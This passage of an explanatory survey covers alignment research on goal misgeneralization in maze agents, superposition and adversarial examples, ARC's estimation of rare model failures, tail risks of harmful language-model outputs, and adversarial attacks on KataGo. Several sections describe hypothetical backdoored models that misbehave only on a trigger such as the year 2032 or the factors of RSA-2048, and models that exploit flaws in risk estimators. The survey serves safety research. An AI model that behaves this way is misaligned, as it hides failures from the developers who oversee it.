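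More computing power shrinks ε. When ε is 0.1%, the trainer could accept a mouse that loses a full point in 10 of the 50 mazes, but not one that does so in all 50. When ε is zero, the mouse has to do as well as possible in every maze that can come up in training. The wrong goal is then a problem only because the trainer's resources are limited.

If *α* is zero, the condition *α* ≤ ε holds even when ε is zero. A mouse that always goes to the corner then has a perfect training score, so even exact optimization gives the trainer no reason to reject it. The cause is a gap in the training data, as in CoinRun when the coin never moved.

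The theorem proves only that a bad policy can pass, not that training will find it. A bad policy can also pass when *α* exceeds ε. If *α* is 2% and ε is 1%, a mouse that ignores the cheese in half of the distinguishing mazes is still within the margin.

### Training against the worst levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a different objective, based on *regret*. A policy's regret in a level is the gap between its score and the best score that any policy could get there. Instead of averaging over a fixed mixture of levels, the trainer uses a second program, the adversary, which chooses the mixture Λ where the policy's regret is highest. The trainer then looks for the policy π that does best against this adversary:

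$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\; \text{Regret}(\pi,\Lambda)$$

If the mouse can see the whole maze, one policy can be optimal in every maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An approximate solution is within ε of that, so its regret is at most ε however the adversary mixes the levels. The adversary could have chosen the mix of levels that occurs in use, so the policy's true score there is within ε of the best, as the second theorem states.

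The trainer is no more precise than before, but the margin now applies to every level separately, so a mouse cannot stay within it by failing only in a few rare mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses only 0.5% in ordinary training, but an adversary that shows it only mazes with the cheese elsewhere would raise its regret to nearly 1.

This guarantee requires that the trainer can produce distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. The adversary must also find the worst levels, which is a difficult search. If it finds only approximately the worst mixture, the guarantee weakens in proportion, and it can weaken further if the policy cannot observe the whole level.

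Choosing the levels with the lowest scores does not work as a substitute for measuring regret. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it, mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese made up about 80% of the adversary's collection for most training mixtures, and the mouse learned almost nothing. An impossible maze has zero regret because no policy could do better, so an adversary that measures regret correctly leaves it out.

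### What happened in the mazes

The researchers built three games on a small grid and varied *α* from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison. Ordinary training drew new mazes from a fixed mixture. They then tested each trained mouse on distinguishing levels.

| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
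| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish that usually holds it | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In the third game, most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was worth picking up. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and only 3 chests, and a mouse with the proxy goal kept gathering keys it could not use. Below the thresholds in the table, the mice did well at the proxy goal in all three games, so their low scores came from pursuing the wrong goal rather than from incompetence.

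These thresholds also depend on how a network receives its information. In Cheese on a Dish, six layers of the input showed the position of the dish and only one showed the cheese. With one dish layer instead of six, ordinary training was fairly robust even at small values of *α*.

Two regret-based methods did better in most cases. The simpler one keeps a collection of levels where the mouse's estimated regret is high and trains on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, also edits those levels to make similar ones. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The best combination was ACCEL with exact regret, calculated by solving each maze with a separate program. It was highly robust in all three games at every *α* above zero, even with one distinguishing level in 100,000.

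Outside a toy problem, nobody can calculate the best possible score for every situation, so a practical estimate of regret is the highest score the agent has ever had in a level minus its current average. In Keys and Chests, chests were so scarce in the distinguishing levels that the mouse rarely got a high score by luck. Its estimated regret was therefore small, and the adversary passed over the levels the mouse needed to train on. ACCEL then did worse than ordinary training.

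The methods also failed when *α* was zero, because the collection never received a distinguishing level. ACCEL succeeded even then once its edits could move the cheese. Those edits supplied the missing levels, so the success does not contradict the first theorem.

Most of these experiments varied the data and the training method but kept the amount of training fixed. They show that rare levels matter, but the role of the trainer's limited computing power is inferred. One further experiment tested this directly by extending ordinary training in Cheese on a Dish from 200 million moves to 1.5 billion. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, the mouse gradually stopped following the dish, as the theorem would suggest if longer training reduces ε. At smaller shares, the extra training helped little. Most regret-based methods still did better with 200 million moves than ordinary training did with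 1.5 billion, although each of their runs took about twice as long as an ordinary run with the same number of moves.

Even this experiment does not separate the effect of computing power from the effect of more data. Ordinary training keeps sampling new mazes, so a mouse that trains 7.5 times as long also sees about 7.5 times as many distinguishing mazes. A test of computing power alone would have to reuse the same mazes.

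### Which wrong goal a network learns

When several goals fit the training, something other than the reward must determine which one an agent learns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents that earned a reward for reaching one object in a maze, such as a red cross. Color and shape always went together, so the agents could not tell from the reward which one mattered. Some agents trained on one object, and others trained on one object and then a second. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

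The agents' choices were mostly consistent, even though nothing in their training covered such choices. A single score for each object predicted which one an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Shape generally counted for more than color. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even for features that had nothing to do with the second object. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could significantly change what the agent preferred.

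Brown and Young's experiment bears on whether two networks that train on the same reward will pursue similar goals. They varied the training history and gave every stage the same 3 million steps, so the experiment does not test the effect of limited resources. Agents that finished training on the same object often had different preferences because of what they had learned earlier. Calculating the best possible score more exactly would not have predicted those preferences.

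### Too many features for the space available

Small changes to an input can fool a classifier. Two possible reasons are computational hardness and the network's limited capacity.

Suppose a network that reads hospital scans has to keep track of three features, a tumor, an implant and a blur, but can store only two numbers. It can give each feature a direction in a plane, with 120 degrees between them. To read off a feature, it measures how far the stored point lies along that feature's direction. The overlap between any two directions is cos 120°, or −½. If the three features have strengths *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub> and *a*<sub>3</sub>, the reading for the tumor is therefore

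$$a_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}a_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}a_3$$

The last two terms are *interference*. When a scan shows only a tumor of strength 1, the readings are 1, −½ and −½. The network can set negative readings to zero and recover the right answer. If a tumor and an implant appear together at full strength, each reads only ½. If all three features appear, they cancel out and every reading is zero. The arrangement works well as long as they rarely occur together.

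Storing more features than there are dimensions in this way is called *superposition*. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) credits Nelson Elhage and colleagues with demonstrating it clearly in small networks. An attacker can exploit it by creating combinations of features that rarely occur in natural images. Suppose the system raises an alarm when the tumor reading is above 0.5, and a scan has a tumor of strength 0.6. Adding 0.15 of implant and 0.15 of blur lowers the reading to 0.45, so the system raises no alarm even though the tumor has not changed. With three numbers instead of two, the network could put the directions at right angles, and the reading would remain 0.6.

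Three features give an attacker only a small advantage, but in a large network many tiny overlaps can add up. If 100 other features each overlap with the tumor feature by 0.1, changing each of them by 0.05 shifts the reading by 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial errors. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. They kept the number of units fixed and made the features rarer, which leads a network to pack more of them into the same space. Vulnerability to adversarial examples generally rose as the networks packed in more features, except for a dip where features lined up in opposite pairs.

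Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse effect and found that *adversarial training*, which trains a network on attacks against itself, reduced superposition in the small networks. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they could not control superposition or measure it directly. Instead, they used a second network to break ResNet18's internal activity down into separate features. The breakdown was more accurate for the adversarially trained versions, so they inferred that these had less superposition. Their explanation of ResNet18 therefore relies partly on a limit on space, which they did not test in that network.

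*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), a replication, suggests that small adversarially trained networks have less superposition because they drop more features altogether. They protect the features they keep by representing less of the input. One would expect this if a network with a fixed amount of space has to trade detail for robustness.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of limited space most directly, by varying it. Small networks received evidence for several classes, passed it through a narrow layer, and had to name the class with the most evidence. When that layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attacks failed. With the width fixed, adding classes steadily made the networks easier to fool. The successful attacks closely matched those calculated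 from the overlaps between features.

They then put a narrow layer before the last step of larger image classifiers. An attack that makes a classifier mistake a truck for a car also changes the scores of classes such as horse and ship. If it works through interference, those side effects should follow the overlaps between the classes. The table gives the correlation between the two for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes:

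| Width of the narrow layer | Correlation between side effects and overlaps | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.3% |

At a width of 10, every class could have its own dimension, and the pattern almost vanished. But attacks still succeeded at that width, so these classifiers must have another weakness. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial errors but not necessary. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the evidence from image classifiers is correlational and covers only the final layer, and that the researchers did not identify the features in earlier layers.

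Space that a network has is not always space that it uses. In another experiment, Stevinson and colleagues removed the narrow layer and left 384 dimensions for the ten classes. They then strengthened *weight decay*, a common training setting that keeps a network's weights small. The number of dimensions that the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The interference came from how they trained the network, since it had plenty of room. A developer who simply builds a wider network may therefore see no benefit. (Width is also fixed once training ends, unlike the extra search that researchers can give Go programs.)

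### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Networks can also learn a shortcut instead of the true rule, much as they can learn a proxy instead of the intended goal. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a shortcut in physics, where the true rule is known. The team simulated 10 million solar systems under Newton's laws and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

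To find out whether it had learned Newton's law, they trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet. Under that law, the force is proportional to the two masses multiplied together and divided by the square of the distance. They then used a program that searches for a formula to match the network's answers. On five different samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, none of them close to the real one. One was

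$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which depends on a single mass and ignores distance. When the researchers applied the same procedure to a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law all five times. The procedure could therefore detect the law when a model's answers followed it.

The same group found a similar shortcut in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always predicted legal ones. When used to reconstruct the board, they often produced a wrong board that still had the correct set of legal moves, because they had kept the information that their training task rewarded.

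Vafa and colleagues did not vary the size of their orbit model, so their orbit results don't show whether it relied on rules of thumb because it was too small to learn the real rule. Their simplest test counts against that explanation. Networks that tracked a marker moving along a line learned its position less well as the line grew from two places to five, although a 12-layer network has far more capacity than five places require.

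Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, did vary the resources. They first blamed the way the original model received its data. That model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so at the start of training it had no information about which bins were neighbors. In a simpler task with the same design, more data helped, with diminishing returns. Representing each word with 768 numbers instead of 32 hardly helped and may have done harm. Cutting the bins to 128 helped a great deal.

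Next they gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many past positions it could see. They tested how accurately they could read two kinds of quantity from its internal activity, where 1 is a perfect score:

| Past positions visible | Gravitational force | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |

With a long view of the past, the network seemed to fit an ellipse to the planet's path and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. With only two positions it could not fit an ellipse so easily, and it computed the force instead. (A quantity that researchers can read from a network's activity is not necessarily one that the network uses.)

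Planets in these simulations do not pull on one another, so every orbit is an exact ellipse. The network can predict orbits correctly by fitting ellipses, and no amount of optimization on orbits alone would force it to prefer Newton's law. Similarly, training in mazes where the cheese is always in the corner does not force an agent to seek the cheese rather than the corner. When Liu and colleagues relaxed the limit on the network's memory, it predicted orbits more accurately but represented the force less well, so the limit had actually favored Newton's law.

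## Theory and experiment: estimating rare behaviour without testing every input

A trainer with unlimited computing power could run a network on every possible input and count the failures. A real trainer tests a sample. If a failure has probability *p* on each input, the chance of missing it in *N* random tests is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}$$

With 10,000 tests, the trainer misses a one-in-a-million failure 99% of the time. A clean result is therefore only weak evidence that the failure rate is 1 in a trillion rather than 1 in 100,000. Over a billion uses, a rate of 1 in 100,000 means about 10,000 failures, while a rate of 1 in a trillion probably means none.

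Some failures may be rare in testing because only a specific signal triggers them. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers who never simulate that year would see nothing wrong.

Estimating how often a network fails is a resource-only problem if the trainer knows which inputs to expect and can recognize a failure. The network's weights determine how often it fails on those inputs, so the trainer's doubt is logical uncertainty. ARC, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, wants to calculate the failure rate from the weights.

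### Multiplying instead of counting

Suppose the hospital's agent leaks records only when a request meets three conditions at once, and each condition is true of one request in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a leak is

$$10^{-6}\times 10^{-6}\times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

A tester would need about 10<sup>18</sup> requests to see one leak. But a tester who knew the agent worked this way could estimate the probability of each condition separately, using about 3 million requests in total, and multiply the results. Multiplying them relies on the *presumption of independence*, which means treating events as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC's *Competing with sampling* uses an example like this to show how knowing a network's structure can replace an impossible number of tests.

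Real networks rarely divide so neatly, so ARC needs a general method. Its *matching sampling principle* is a conjecture that one always exists. For any network design, there should be an estimator 𝔾 that works for every setting θ of the weights, given an explanation π of the network's structure. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights. For every margin ε, the estimator must meet three requirements:

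- **Time.** It takes no longer than about 1/ε<sup>2</sup> runs of the network.
- **Accuracy.** Its average squared error is no larger than that of 1/ε<sup>2</sup> random samples:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\,M_\theta(c,x)\big]$$

- **Method.** It is *mechanistic*, meaning that it deduces the answer from the network's structure.

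Here *M*<sub>θ</sub>(*c*, *x*) is the network's output, *x* is a random input, and *c* is a randomly chosen question about the network. Without *c*, the explanation could simply contain the answer.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, so it has about a million possible inputs, and a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0. If someone tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, sampling would give an estimated average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 inputs as 1, keep its estimate of 0 for the rest, and output about 0.0001. It can output 1 only if the explanation gives a reason why the other inputs should also produce 1.

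Although this looks perverse because the sampler is probably right, the rule is meant for networks that may behave differently when tested. Such a network can mislead anyone who generalizes from tests, but it cannot change its own weights to hide what they compute.

An explanation can also save work in harmless cases. Suppose a program reads 100 bits and answers yes on 49% of inputs. A sampler needs about 10,000 runs to distinguish this from 50%. If the explanation shows that only the first ten bits matter, the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer. With time for only 512 runs, it would do slightly better than sampling. Cases like this are why the principle is limited to matching sampling in general. ARC hopes for much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure to use.

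### Cumulant propagation

The clearest success so far is on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of layered network, with random weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and sets negative results to zero. The network's inputs follow a bell curve, and the task is to estimate the average output of one given network over all inputs.

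Their method, *cumulant propagation*, describes all the inputs at once by a few summary numbers called cumulants. The first cumulants are averages. The second are variances and covariances, which measure how widely each number varies and how pairs vary together. The third and higher cumulants measure departures from a bell curve, and are zero if there are none. ARC introduced the method in 2022, and the new version works like this:

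1. Start with the inputs. Each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and all other cumulants are zero.
2. Pass the cumulants through the first set of weights. This step is exact. If a neuron adds 0.6 times one input to 0.8 times another, its average is 0 and its variance is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.
3. Work out what happens when negative values become zero. The neuron's average rises from 0 to about 0.40 and its variance falls to about 0.34. For many neurons together, the exact answer is an infinite series, so the method keeps the largest terms and drops the rest.
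4. Repeat for each layer. The first cumulants of the last layer are the estimated average outputs.

A summary of a neuron's values, such as their average and variance, can be used to estimate how often events too rare to sample occur, without running the network on any input. For example, if the values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, a formula immediately shows that they exceed 5 about once in 3.5 million inputs. If the distribution differs slightly from a bell curve, higher cumulants can be used to correct the estimate.

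Accuracy depends on the highest order of cumulant tracked, *K*, and on the width, *n*, the number of neurons per layer. For a fixed number of layers, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n<sup>K</sup>*, so doubling the width with *K* = 3 divides it by about eight. A simpler version of the method did not become more accurate with width, because it dropped terms that are small for two different neurons, whose covariance is typically around 1/√*n*, but not for a neuron paired with itself. Wu and colleagues found this fault by analyzing the errors mathematically, and treated those terms separately.

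If the network is wide enough, the best version of the method provably reaches a given small error about *n* times faster than sampling, ignoring constant factors. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions rather than ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, but experiments with ReLU gave similar results. On networks with 4 hidden layers and a width of 256, the method sometimes matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations.

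Its advantage was greater for rare events. The researchers asked how often a neuron's value would exceed 3, and allowed about as many operations as running 5,695 samples. When an event has probability *p*, the typical error of *N* samples, as a fraction of *p*, is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

For an event 100 times rarer than 1/*N*, or about 1 in 570,000 here, this error is 10, or 1,000%. Always guessing zero would give an error of only 100%. Cumulant propagation's error was under 30%, and it beat the alternatives until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1/*N*.

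The method's advantage over sampling shrinks sharply as networks get deeper. At a width of 256, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 layers, it began to lose to sampling when *K* reached 4. A wider network should restore the advantage, but nobody knows how to match sampling when the number of layers grows along with the width. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also reports that the method often takes longer than sampling in practice, even when it uses fewer operations, because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimize it for hardware.

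The largest gap is between random and trained networks. In a random network, activity stays close to a bell curve, so a few low-order corrections are enough. Training can make particular high-order corrections important, and the method does not identify which ones to track. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, it learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suspect the estimates became less reliable as the weights stopped being random.

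ARC has extended the approach to other random problems. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* includes a version of 3-SAT, the problem behind the hospital's roster, in which the task is to estimate how many solutions a random set of rules has. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks. Even tiny trained networks are still difficult. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a set of them, with between 8 and 1,408 weights, that serve as hard test cases for explaining a network completely.

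### Rare outputs of trained language models

The first test of these ideas on trained networks used small language models, and ARC's preferred approach did not perform best. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used models with one, two or four layers. They generated random text of eight kinds, such as Spanish words or Python code, and asked how often a model would produce a particular next word or word fragment. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these with about 4.3 billion runs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536.

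One approach was *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from an altered distribution *q* where the rare output is more common. It corrects for the change by weighting each input *x* by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p* is the original distribution. If a failing input is 1,000 times as common under *q* as under *p*, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure.

The other approach was closer to ARC's. It recorded the model's internal activity just before the output and split each record into two parts that were uncorrelated across the sample. It then combined every first part with every second part, as if the two parts were independent. This turned 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counted how many would produce the rare output.

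Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling was more accurate. Wu and Hilton still preferred to pursue estimates from the model's internal activity, because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the rare output. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen result is infeasible, but treating the bits as random gives a probability of about 1 in 2<sup>256</sup>. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is also much like adversarial training, since both rely on examples of failure. An estimate from internal activity could provide warning of a failure without an example.

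*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) revisits the same models and makes the comparison less clear. It points out that Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs. The method that assumed independence avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest outputs. Two uncorrelated parts may still be dependent, because their large values may tend to occur together or apart.

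Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Six steps that each have a 1 in 10 chance, given the step before, make a one-in-a-million event, and each step takes far fewer samples to estimate. The method searches the model's internal activity for states that come closer and closer to producing the rare output. Its estimates were less biased than those of the independence method but more scattered. It also assumes a particular shape for the distribution of activity, and where the real shape differed, its estimates were sometimes much too low. A tester who worries more about missing a danger than about false alarms might prefer the method that errs on the high side.

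A single word is seldom dangerous, so other researchers estimate the chance of a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around their safety training. They compared the models' default answers with 10,000 random answers to each request:

| Model | Requests with a harmful default answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
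|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To avoid generating so many answers, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activity, sampled from that version and reweighted the results. The estimates matched those from 10,000 samples of the original model but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. But harmless rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another. The method can also miss kinds of harm that the unsafe version rarely produces.

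Two newer methods direct the search differently. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and devote more of the budget to partial answers that seem likely to end in the rare event. The ideal guide would be the exact probability that each partial answer ends in that event. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that relying on this probability is circular, because at the start of an answer it is the number the tester wants to estimate.

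### Forecasting from the worst cases seen so far

A developer may also want to predict how bad the worst case will become as more people use a model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behavior. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but they still differ, and the largest ones tend to grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. If *Q*(*n*) is the level that one query in *n* exceeds, then

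$$-\log Q(n) \propto n^{-k}$$

for some constant *k* above zero, once *n* is large enough. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10<sup>−6</sup> and the worst of 1,000 has 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, from 6 to 4. It should be about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000, which means that the worst query would succeed about once in 60 attempts. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

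They tested this on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. The method also predicted how likely a model was to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions.

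These forecasts covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, with both sets of queries drawn from the same source. Real users change what they ask, and attackers adapt to the model. The trend also has to be visible in the test set. If a model is harmful only when the year is 2032, its probability of causing harm might be negligible on every test query, and the forecast would then underestimate the risk.

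### When an estimate deserves trust

Researchers measured the accuracy of all these methods by checking them against much larger samples. Wu and colleagues used about 17 billion inputs for each random network. A developer could check a method this way on moderately rare failures and then rely on it for rarer ones, but this assumes that the rarer failures arise in the same way. ARC's rule forbids that kind of assumption about a network, so the estimate would also need a structural argument.

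Structural arguments have their own unproved assumptions. One of ARC's examples estimates how many numbers up to about a billion have an even number of prime factors. If each number is like an independent coin flip, about half do. When the example appeared, mathematicians had proved that even and odd are equally common in the long run, but not that the numbers behave independently. ARC noted that independence would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude have since proved. The hypothesis implies that even and odd counts balance almost as closely as coin flips would, which is the part of independence that this estimate needs. Unlike the prime numbers, which nobody chose, a network's weights are selected during training for how well the network performs.

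Wrongly assuming independence can make a risk estimate far too low. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until early 2025, gives an example in *Low Probability Estimation*, part of a series on obstacles in ARC's agenda. Suppose a model does something catastrophic when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 test prompts. Assuming independence gives an estimated risk of (2/10,000)<sup>3</sup>, or 8 in a trillion. But if the three properties always occur together, the risk is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher.

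The correlation in this example is a fact about the people who write prompts, so analyzing the weights might not reveal it. When Matolcsi worked at ARC, its answer was that an estimate only needs to reflect what the model itself knows. Matolcsi spent a year trying to understand what that meant and still could not explain it. ARC's newer answer is that researchers can learn about the world from samples, because the world has not been optimized to fool them, but should analyze the model mechanistically. For example, if inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown average, researchers can estimate the average from data and use it to calculate the network's behaviour. This is clearer, but ARC has spent very little time working out how to apply it to real data.

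ARC also believes that whenever an independence assumption fails inside a network, the failure has a reason that an explanation can include. But finding that reason could be infeasible. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be *obfuscated*, or rewritten so that no efficient observer learns anything from the code beyond what running it would reveal. If a network's weights were obfuscated in this way, a mechanistic estimator would find nothing useful in them. An observer with unlimited computing power could still try every input, so this obstacle exists only for observers with limited resources.

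ARC proposes watching the network during training and recording each piece of structure as it forms, before anything can obscure it. A stronger version of the matching sampling principle holds that a program running alongside training could build the explanation in about the same time as training takes. This would roughly double the computation needed for training. The approach would not help someone who receives only the finished weights, such as a hospital that downloads an open model. No one yet knows how to do it. ARC admits that it has yet to find a non-trivial problem of this type that it fully understands, and says that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

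Matolcsi's other objections would apply even to a good estimator. Developers want to train models to lower the estimated risk, and a model could do this by exploiting errors in the estimator, as models do with flawed reward models. The estimate also depends on which inputs the developers consider. Christiano once described an AI that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, which nobody has found. A random string of the right length has a chance of about 10<sup>−308</sup> of being one of them. A perfect estimator would therefore give a negligible risk, so training would have almost nothing to reduce, but the AI would still turn against its developers once someone factored the number. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts that this case needs a more sophisticated method, and nobody has proposed one.

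## Experiments that change how much a model computes

Training experiments, such as those with the mice in mazes, rarely separate the effect of computation from that of data. *Test-time compute*, the computation a trained model spends on a single task, is easier to isolate because researchers can let the model search deeper or reason longer without changing its weights or the task. If a failure comes from too little test-time compute, it should become less common as the model uses more.

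### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Researchers can set exactly how much a program searches when it plays the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones, and capture a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. The free program KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, then searches possible continuations. It gets stronger with more *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

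Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a fixed copy and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the weights. When KataGo played without search, an early version of the adversary won 99.9% of games by tricking KataGo into passing too soon. The researchers blocked that trick with a simple rule and trained the adversary again.

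The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary is otherwise a poor player and loses to human amateurs.

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but only slowly:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
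|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but the fall from 97.3% is too large to be explained that way. At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

Perfect play would not have this weakness, so by the resource test the problem disappears when the AI's limit on computing power is removed. But Go has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, and KataGo's network guides which positions the search examines. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search rarely examines moves that threaten it. That probably explains why increasing the visits about 2,400-fold prevented only a quarter of the losses.

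A player can avoid the trap without a deep search, since people who understand the attack can easily tell a novice how to defend against it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's games and beat KataGo after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would normally be almost certain to win. Unlimited search would make up for what KataGo's network fails to recognize, but a better network could avoid the mistake with very little search.

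### Defenses against the Go attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon won hardly any games. After more training, the adversary won 47% of games against a defended version that used 4,096 visits and 17.5% when that version used 100,000.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later version of this defense and two others. In one, they trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the type of network. KataGo's usual network builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, so it might misjudge large groups. A vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, might not. New adversaries beat all three, each time by capturing a ring:

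| Defense | KataGo's visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added to training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against an adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer also failed, so the usual type of network can't be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect *self-play*, in which a program trains against copies of itself, because a copy with the same blind spot never exploits it.

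Search did seem to help more once a network had trained against the attack. The original adversary had beaten the undefended program almost every time at 4,096 visits. Another adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Search also reduced a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. The attack that exploited this weakness won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it weakened more than the ring attacks did when KataGo searched more.

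KataGo's objective was to win throughout, so these experiments do not involve a wrong goal. They matter for alignment because developers may use a network to evaluate plans that another AI has optimized to pass that evaluation. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, but the adversary could adapt, often with a small fraction of the computation used to train its opponent. An AI that keeps optimizing its plans against the network resembles the adaptive adversary more than a fixed attack.

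### Language models that reason for longer

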